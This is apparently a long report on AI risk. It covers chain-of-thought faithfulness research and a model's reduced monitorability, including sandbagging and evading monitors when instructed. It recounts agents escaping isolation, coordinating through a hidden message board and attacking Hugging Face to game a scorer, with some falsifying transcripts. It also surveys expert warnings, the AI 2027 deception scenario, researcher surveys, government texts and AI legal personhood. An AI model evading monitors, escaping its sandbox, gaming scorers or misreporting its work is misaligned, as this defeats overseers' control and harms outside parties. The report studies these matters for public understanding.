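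### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

Most recent language models write out a chain of thought before they answer. This text is much easier to read than a list of numbers, but it may leave out whatever determined the answer.

To test whether a model's explanations reveal what influenced its answers, researchers have planted an influence and checked whether the model mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and wrote plausible explanations that hardly ever mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models the same questions with and without a hint. If a model switched to the answer in the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25 per cent of these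 cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39 per cent.

Both models are old by now, and a model can easily leave a hint that gives away the answer out of its chain of thought, because using the hint takes no work. But on a hard problem, such as a long calculation, a model may need to write down intermediate results and read them back, because it can do only so much between one token and the next. The chain of thought is then part of the work, so a reader is more likely to find the real reasons in it.

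In July 2025 Tomek Korbak and about forty other researchers, many of them from competing AI companies, published a position paper on reading chains of thought for signs of bad behaviour. Gizmodo reports that it described the method as valuable but "fragile", and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was a co-author. The researchers gave several reasons for this fragility. Training that rewards only results could make the text drift away from ordinary language, as it had with Facebook's bargaining programs. Training a model to produce reasoning that looks good could teach it to leave out the bad parts. A new design might also let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

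Fourteen months later, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, states that Astra could control its chain of thought better than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to The Stack, the system card, the technical report on the model, describes "significantly lower full-context monitorability" than for Sol at most output lengths. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes evade them on sabotage tasks.

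OpenAI cautioned that the findings came largely from tests in which people had instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of secret messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and inferred that the risk might be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reported that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra got about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. These are the company's own measurements, although it had little commercial reason to exaggerate the bad news. Fewer flags are also less reassuring if the monitors rely on text that now reveals less.

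Astra uses a design called a looped Transformer, which passes its numbers through the same layers several times, allowing more computation for each token it produces. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent it set for other companies, which might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

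All this evidence concerns opacity, and it is mixed. People could read more of a model's internal patterns in 2026 than before, but the written reasoning of OpenAI's newest model had become less revealing. That decline is worrying for anyone who relies on the written reasoning, but it does not mean that Astra's reasons were too deep for people to understand. The monitors were looking for ordinary misconduct, which would have been easy to understand if the model's reasoning had mentioned it.

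### What investigators learned about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents spent several days breaking into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices for six days, over three visits.

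OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on tasks from ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into that way, though nobody intended this. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get passing scores on tasks they could not complete.

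This is the clearest case so far of Wiener's point that understanding can come too late. The agents sent about nine messages or files a minute on average, day and night. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 146 eight-hour working days. In the early morning of 11 July, one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's server return data it should not have shared. By that afternoon, hundreds of agents had dropped other work to join in and were running their own code on the company's servers.

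Investigators were later able to reconstruct much of what happened from about 1,300 transcripts, which included chains of thought and covered slightly more than 90 per cent of the activity on the message board. They identified the agent that started the board and another that handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. They could also see why agents joined. One wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", and many recognised that the attack was outside their task but took part to help the others. These agents, nearly all instances of an unreleased research model, wrote incriminating reasons in their chains of thought.

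Some of the material was harder to read because many messages were long strings of abbreviations in capital letters, and the investigators marked passages of reasoning they could not understand. More context usually helped, which suggests that these messages, like those of the Facebook programs, were shorthand rather than inhuman ideas. The records were also not entirely reliable, since agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out that they had missed less obvious ones.

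The larger problem was that three people could not read so much text in six days. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data in a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The Sol agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that an action was plainly malicious. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had been running Sol too, which also made it an awkward choice for the analysis. METR noticed no deliberate deception in the analysis but was not confident that it would have caught any.

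METR expected that a careful human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes. If so, people failed to follow the agents almost entirely because of speed and volume, rather than because the agents' plans were too clever for them. The investigators still did not know why a large share of the agents all stopped at once early on 12 July, or why the agents expected the scorer to read their actions but not their reasoning.

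They also did not investigate how training had made the agents so willing to join in, which they and OpenAI had agreed to leave out of scope. One researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to cooperate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain it. Reading more transcripts would not settle this, because a transcript records only what an agent wrote and did after training. Someone would have to compare models trained in different ways, or look for the tendency in the model's numbers, of which people can still interpret only a small part.

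## Experts and governments on losing control, 2014 to 2026

In May 2014 Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote an article in *The Independent* prompted by the new film *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays a researcher whose mind moves into a computer. They warned that it would be a mistake to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. They wrote that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can control it at all.

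Hawking went further in a BBC interview that December. The interviewer had asked about his new speech software, which learned to guess his next word. He answered that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, because it would redesign itself ever faster while people evolved slowly. His argument combined Good's intelligence explosion with Butler's rivalry between species. He offered no new evidence for either idea, but he reached far more people than Good had.

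Elon Musk read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that summer and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at MIT that developing it was "summoning the demon". Fourteen months later he co-founded OpenAI, and in 2023 he started another AI company, xAI. Founding these companies can be consistent with his warnings, since someone who expects others to build a dangerous machine may want to build it first and more carefully. But if several companies reason this way, they create the race they were worried about.

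Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, replied in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell later answered that the AI industry was more like people planning to move to Mars without asking what they would breathe there. Ng was right that no system in 2015 came close to escaping human control. He and Russell disagreed about how early to start preparing.

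### One sentence about extinction

The warnings multiplied after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. It also asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no major laboratory stopped such training.

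In a one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, called for making the prevention of human extinction through AI "a global priority" and put the risk on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reprints the statement. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers behind modern neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

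The sentence does not explain how AI might kill everyone, so people with different fears could sign it. One signatory might expect a terrorist to design a virus with a chatbot's help, while another might expect the chatbot's successors to take over. The statement is good evidence that leading researchers took extinction seriously, but it shows little about how many expected people to lose control of AI.

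### Hinton and Suleyman on digital species

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to talk freely about these dangers. He had come to think that digital minds might have an advantage over biological ones, because exact copies of a network can share what they learn. A thousand copies of a model could each read a different book, then combine the changes to their internal numbers so that every copy gains something from all thousand books, whereas people would have to tell one another about the books a sentence at a time. A network can also run on another computer if the original is destroyed, as long as someone has kept the numbers.

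In his Nobel Prize speech in December 2024, Hinton warned of "digital beings that are more intelligent than ourselves" and said that nobody knew whether people could stay in control of them. His argument gives more support to the claim that machines may surpass people than to the claim that they are a species. Natural selection needs individuals that differ, but copies can pool their learning in this way only while they remain nearly identical, so copies that constantly merge are more like one mind than separate individuals.

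In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton suggested giving AI something like a maternal instinct, because a baby and its mother are a rare case of a less intelligent being influencing a more intelligent one. But a baby cannot overrule its mother when she is wrong about what it needs, just as the people in Jack Williamson's fiction could not stop the humanoids that cared for them.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, used the word "species" more optimistically in a TED talk in April 2024, describing AI as "something like a new digital species". He asked the audience not to take this too literally, and predicted that people would come to see AIs as companions. He thought that "tool" no longer fitted systems that hold conversations, remember and make plans. Suleyman also wants developers to be very cautious about letting AI act on its own or improve itself. People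 would therefore decide what his digital species became, which would make it less like a rival.

### A scenario, a book and a petition

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo published with four co-writers in April 2025, tells a month-by-month story of losing control of AI. A fictional American company called OpenBrain trains a series of AI agents, each of which helps develop the next. Agent-1 speeds up the company's work on algorithms by about 50 per cent. Agent-3 stops reasoning in English and instead passes itself long lists of numbers, which hold more information than words but are unreadable to people. By September 2027 Agent-4 is making about a year's progress every week. The company then finds evidence that Agent-4 has been deceiving it and is planning to make the next agent loyal to Agent-4.

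The scenario "AI 2027" has two endings. In one, the fictional company OpenBrain continues developing its AI because a Chinese rival is only a few months behind, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, OpenBrain returns to models that reason in readable English, and a small committee ends up in charge of obedient superintelligences.

In both endings, whether people keep control depends largely on whether they can read the machine's reasoning. The story therefore gives a concrete account of how failing to understand a machine could lead to losing control of it, a link that earlier writers mostly asserted. The dates are much less reliable because they depend on estimates of how much each agent would speed up research, which nobody could measure in advance. Kokotajlo himself thought in 2025 that events would probably happen somewhat later than in the story.

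Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The title states their conclusion, on the condition that someone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods. They argue as follows:

1. Developers grow an AI by training it, so they cannot write its goals into it.
2. Training can produce goals that differ from the ones the developers intended. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, and people went on to invent sweeteners that supply none.
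3. A superintelligence with such goals would have other uses for the earth's energy and materials, and no reason to leave enough for us.
4. People would lose a conflict with it, as a beginner loses to a chess program, though nobody can predict how.
5. Nobody can learn from the first failure, because nobody survives it.

They want an international treaty that would stop the work and have inspectors monitor anyone who owns more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024.

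Many critics accept that the danger is real but not that disaster is certain. They point out that nothing checked evolution's results against a plan, whereas developers test and retrain a model many times. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that tests on a system too weak to escape do not show what it would do once it could escape. This is a fair reply, but it assumes that systems go from weak to dangerous in one jump. If they improve gradually, people will see smaller failures first and can learn from them. Nobody died in the attack on Hugging Face, for example. The book's fifth step does not apply to such cases, though it is uncertain whether developers learn enough from them.

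The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. They included Hinton and Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The heads of the leading AI companies had signed the 2023 statement, which required nothing of them, but they did not sign this one, which would have stopped their main project. One practical objection is that scientists may be unable to agree that a machine is safe before anyone has built one. Supporters could reply that regulators approve reactor designs before construction, although those regulators have data from earlier reactors.

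### The ten per cent of September 2026

According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, people who predicted disaster had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, until the attack on Hugging Face. Then, in September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI would kill all humans in the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

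Hinton told the BBC that 10 per cent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate the chance. There are no past extinctions by AI from which to calculate a rate, so the figure expresses how worried these people are. It also changes easily as others repeat it. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) applies the estimate to "this decade", which ends in about three years, while the article itself has Hubinger's phrase "next decade".

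In the same article, David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, describes a slower danger. People increasingly hand decisions to AI, including whom to kill in war. This passive loss of control does not require a superintelligence or a hostile machine.

### Gebru and Torres on the movement's ancestry

In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced both the pursuit of superhuman AI and the fear of it to a single movement. TESCREAL is their acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to improve human beings with technology, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the far future. The other five overlap with these two in members, money and ideas.

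Gebru and Torres argue that this bundle descends from eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. They say the later movement also ranks people by intelligence and accepts harm to people now for the sake of a perfected future. In their view, those who promise paradise through AI and those who predict doom both believe that a superintelligence will decide humanity's fate. The two groups also have practical ties. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of the company's first large investors, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute helped organise.

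They also argue that nobody can adequately test the safety of a system meant to do everything, because it has no list of intended uses. An engineer can test a bridge because she knows what loads it has to carry. They recommend building systems for specific, well-defined tasks.

An idea with bad origins can still be true, and this account of the origins is also incomplete. Butler wrote about machine successors in 1863, two years before Francis Galton published his first essay on breeding talented people, and Wiener's bottle factory example does not come from eugenics. People who do not care about the far future can still object to extinction, because it would kill everyone alive today.

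The ancestry matters more for explaining why investors have put so much money into general AI instead of narrower tools. In *Will AI really lead to human extinction?*, Kohout (2026), who spent years building and researching AI, similarly argues that the industry's ideologies help to explain its contradictions. The engineering argument holds regardless of this history. It even supports people who fear losing control, because they too worry about systems that nobody can test.

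### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025. They think AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but over decades and under human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of a method from its use. When factories first got electricity, many simply replaced the steam engine with one large motor and gained little. The big improvement came decades later, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because a hospital, for example, has to test a system, train its staff and settle who is liable.

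Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, since people have never relied on their brains alone and can use AI themselves. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading someone to act against her own interests. A machine would need such abilities to take over by outwitting people.

To keep control, they would rely on methods engineers already use, such as giving a system only the access it needs, watching what it does and installing automatic cut-offs. A system with harmful goals would also have to do well in small jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few licensed companies, since that would concentrate power and let a single failure do more damage. They would rather make hospitals, banks and power grids better able to withstand attacks from any source.

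Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will suddenly run every hospital. It is less reassuring about AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research the day they finish training it. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), an outside review by METR in November found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the change to help from AI. *AI 2027* describes this kind of feedback, although its scenario goes much further, to a year's progress every week.

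The Hugging Face attack is evidence for both sides. OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents, an ordinary precaution that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and the isolation failed. But it was an ordinary failure that better computer security could have prevented.

In November 2025 the two Princeton scientists wrote an article with Kokotajlo and some of his co-writers. They agreed that existing AI was a normal technology, that a machine able to do everything people can do would not be one, and that a secret intelligence explosion inside a company would be bad. They still disagreed about how soon such a machine might arrive, but a government could require companies to report on their internal use of AI without settling that question.

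### The charge of distraction

Gebru responded to the pause letter of March 2023 within days, together with three co-writers of an earlier paper on language models. They argued that talk of powerful future minds drew attention away from harm that companies were already doing, and made it seem as if machines had caused it. In 2020, for example, Detroit police held Robert Williams for about thirty hours because they relied on face-recognition software that had wrongly matched him to a video of a shoplifter.

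Other critics suspected a commercial motive. They argued that a company advertises its product by calling it dangerously powerful, and might prefer rules about hypothetical machines to rules about the data it uses today. Coxon anticipated this criticism and insisted that his colleagues' fear was "not a marketing stunt". His resignation makes a commercial motive unlikely in his case, but some executives who sign statements may still have one.

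The charge holds only if attention to one danger reduces attention to the other. This can happen, since legislatures have limited time and newspapers have limited space, but experiments have found little sign that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. The EU's AI Act covers both kinds of harm, and far more of it deals with uses like hiring software and police cameras than with loss of control. Some remedies help with both. A law that let outsiders inspect face-recognition systems would have helped Williams, and inspectors might also notice an agent trying to get out of a test.

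### What researchers answer in surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers about these questions since 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the 2023 round, in which 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences and journals took part. Different groups, chosen at random, got different versions of the question about extinction:

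| Respondents in 2023 estimated the probability that | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI will cause this | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances will cause this within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. The median in the second row is twice the median for AI causing extinction in any way, even though losing control of AI is only one of those ways and so cannot be more likely than all of them together. Mentioning a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. According to the journal version by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and others, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes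 as bad as extinction.

The same survey asked whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, meaning that the AI would correctly explain its decision process in a way people can understand. Only about 20 per cent of respondents thought this more likely than not. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists the question under interpretability. It concerns opacity, not ideas too deep for people to understand, so a respondent could expect poor explanations in 2028 and still think that better tools would provide good ones later.

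AI Impacts published the next round of its survey in September 2026, under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The details here come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses in December 2024 and got 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment had risen from 5 to 10 per cent. Across all three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

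The answers about timing depended even more on wording. Half the respondents gave machines at least an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For the automation of every *occupation*, the year was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should not be 56 years after the first. The researchers who ran the survey could not fully explain the gap, and quoting only one of the dates understates the uncertainty.

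About nine in ten of the people invited did not reply, and they may have been less worried than those who did. If none of them would have given a figure of 10 per cent or more, the worried half would be only about 760 people, or 4 per cent of those invited. That is very unlikely, because people had to decide whether to reply without knowing most of the questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method against such criticisms. The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, and the leading companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

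A self-selected audience can give very different answers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who came to a talk at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the first question in the table. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5 per cent.

The 2024 respondents disagreed about how fast AI should develop. When they were asked what speed over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose faster, 29 per cent the current speed and 34 per cent slower. False information worried 83 per cent of them, while powerful AI with badly chosen goals worried 46 per cent. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. These results are compatible, because someone can think a disaster has a 10 per cent chance and still worry more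 about something more likely.

### What governments have put in writing

Official texts have addressed the fear selectively. The table compares seven of them, including two published in the last week of September 2026.

| Text | Machines surpass people | People do not understand them | People lose control | New species | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No | Partly: capabilities "not fully understood" | Yes: "unintended issues of control" | No | No |
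| EU AI Act, 2024 | No | Partly: overseers must understand a system's limits | Yes | Only self-copying, in a recital | Yes, in stages |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | No | Partly: deception by models | Yes: one of four main risks | Only self-replication | No, but helps companies show that they obey the Act |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | No | Partly: deception of developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | On some tests | Partly: behaviour hard to predict | As a possibility on which experts disagree | Only self-replication | No |
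| White House Accord, 2026 | In its title | No | In part: models that hack "in unintended ways" | No | No |
| US–China dialogue, 2026 | In its American name | No | Implied, through incidents | No | No |

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England in November 2023. All of the texts deal with control in some way, which is sensible because a regulator can require a stop button without deciding whether the machine is more intelligent than people. None of them describes AI as a new species, though some raise the concern that models might copy themselves.

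California's SB 53 sets binding rules for catastrophic risks, which it defines as those in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. The risks it lists include a model evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish a plan for dealing with such risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, or face fines of up to a million dollars per violation. But the law leaves the content of the plan largely to the company, which can make compliance easier by writing a weaker plan.

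The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September is less demanding. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed that each company will monitor its models, appoint an internal team to check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the results (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up these terms as "police yourselves". President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that it cannot be legally enforced. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or standard testing method.

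The title is also misleading, because on the same day Trump ordered the US government to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. In official US usage, the phrase now covers even a program that sorts job applications, so it no longer implies that a machine surpasses humans.

The United States and China use different terms even when describing their own agreement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting "SI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares this with the Chinese text, which uses "AI" in both places. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, but the ministry did not adopt it.

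If an AI agent from one country broke into a hospital's computers in the other, a prompt warning through the channel might keep the victim from mistaking an accident for an attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report incidents and then agree on which were serious enough to pass on. By mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

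At the September summit, Xi Jinping had called for AI to remain "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). After he and Trump met again in Shenzhen in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as applying this first to "any military decisions" and then to any "major military operation". A drone that picks a single target by itself would break the first rule but probably not the second. None of the statements released after the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so no written text shows which he meant.

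### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its limits on chip exports. Two days later, the journalist Kathy Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the leaders of some rival companies supported him.

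The first proposal has advanced furthest. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators, and the accord of 29 September included a weaker form of outside review. Less than two months after the call, METR reported that Anthropic had doubled its pace.

On 30 November Amodei announced a delay in training Anthropic's next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the announcement as part of a sequel to the September essay. Anthropic put off the first stage of training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

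Six weeks can matter in an industry where the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. But if Anthropic really works twice as fast as it did a year ago, it could stop completely for six weeks and still do in the other 46 weeks of the year what used to take 92. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) also notes that smaller research projects continue, so the stop is only partial.

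In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and a power to block models whose safeguards are inadequate for their abilities. The speed limits would legally restrict the process that Good described in 1965. To enforce them, inspectors would have to find out how much of a company's research its AI was doing, so the rest of the plan depends on the embedded evaluators.

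OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, replied within hours and proposed flexible limits on how far a system may surpass human intelligence. Kevin Kelly pointed out in 2017 that intelligence has no single scale, so a regulator would probably have to set separate limits for particular abilities, such as breaking into computers.

Others thought Amodei had asked for too little. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence while trying to set an example of safety, and he calls that example "woefully inadequate". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had written a week before the essay that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for an urgent pause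 and a ban on superintelligence. Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good" but that "we have to watch it", and he has promised to oppose any international regulation that would stifle it. In early December, Amodei's speed limits remained a proposal, and Anthropic's own delay depended on a decision the company would make in January.

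## Legal personhood for AI in statutes, courts and scholarship, 1992 to 2026

The audits and speed limits that Amodei wants would bind the companies that build AI, because an AI system has no legal duties of its own. A translation program can agree on a price with a customer, but the contract is between the customer and the company that runs the program. The company keeps the fee, and the customer can sue the company if the translation is wrong. If the program were a legal person, it could make the contract in its own name, keep the fee, and sue a customer who refused to pay, and a customer could sue it over a mistake.

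None of this requires the program to be conscious. Companies are legal persons without being conscious, and New Zealand has recognised a river, the Whanganui, as one too. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes two theories of legal personhood. On the usual theory, a legal person is anything with legal rights or duties. The rival theory treats personhood as a bundle of particular rights and duties, as Bryson and her colleagues did, so a program could have a bank account but not a vote.

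Liebman knows of only one case, a doubtful one, in which a state has recognised an AI system as a person. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, but it never released any document to confirm this.

### A program as trustee

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, Solum (1992) asked whether a program could serve as a trustee, who holds property for someone else's benefit, such as money left for a grandchild's education. He imagined a program that at first only advises a human trustee on investments. Later it makes nearly all the decisions while the human signs the papers, and eventually someone setting up a trust names the program itself as trustee. *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning* describes this as the first of Solum's two thought experiments. In the second, an AI claims constitutional rights for its own sake.

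Solum considered two main objections to using the program as trustee. One was that it could not take responsibility, because it would have no money to repay the grandson if it broke the terms of the trust. He answered that insurance could cover the loss. This is a good answer for careless mistakes, although somebody would have to pay the premiums and the insurer would want to know how the program worked.

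The other objection was that a trustee needs judgement. Suppose the grandmother's instructions allow payments only for university fees, and the grandson wins a place at a drama school that is not a university. A program that followed the instructions literally might defeat her purpose, just as Wiener's bottle factory defeated its owner's. She could have the program refer such questions to a human adviser, but if there were many, the adviser would really be the trustee.

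Whether a program has enough judgement depends on what it can do. In his abstract, Solum called the question "only theoretical" because no program of the time came close to having enough. Today's language models could at least discuss the drama school sensibly. His approach has held up well because it replaces an argument about what a machine is with a test of whether it can do a particular job. But a program that passed the test would still not need to be a legal person. A bank could act as trustee and use the program, and the grandson could then sue a solvent bank.

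### Inventors, authors and gaps in liability

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has tried for years to have his AI systems recognised as inventors and authors. He named one of them, DABUS, as the inventor of a food container and a flashing light. South Africa, which grants patents without examining whether applications meet all the legal requirements, accepted one of his applications in 2021. A US appeals court ruled against him in 2022, and the UK Supreme Court in 2023, because both countries' patent statutes require an inventor to be human.

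Thaler had no more success with copyright. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that an AI system is not an "author" under the Copyright Act, as Liebman notes. The court pointed to rules that make little sense for a machine, such as copyright lasting for the author's lifetime plus 70 years. The US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in March 2026.

Headlines about these rulings overstate their bearing on personhood. The judges were interpreting words in particular statutes, and none of them had to decide how intelligent the machines were. Thaler also wanted the patents and the copyright for himself, as the machines' owner. The rulings do give applicants a reason to play down a machine's contribution, since a patent application can succeed only if it names a human inventor.

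The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, considered legal personhood for AI in *AI and the Law*, a discussion paper of July 2025. It was concerned that an autonomous system might cause harm for which no person was liable, and making some systems legal persons was the most radical response it discussed. It thought existing systems were probably not advanced enough to justify this, and noted the danger that developers would use personhood to escape liability. The paper was meant to start a debate and did not recommend the change.

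The European Parliament had considered electronic personhood for the same reason but dropped the idea. Liebman adds that giving AI a duty to pay damages would probably also mean giving it a right to own property.

### States that refuse in advance

Idaho passed the first American law against AI personhood in March 2022. It provides that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". The first draft said "animals", which includes human beings, and did not protect companies, which are arguably inanimate objects. The sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, corrected both problems in a new version a few days later.

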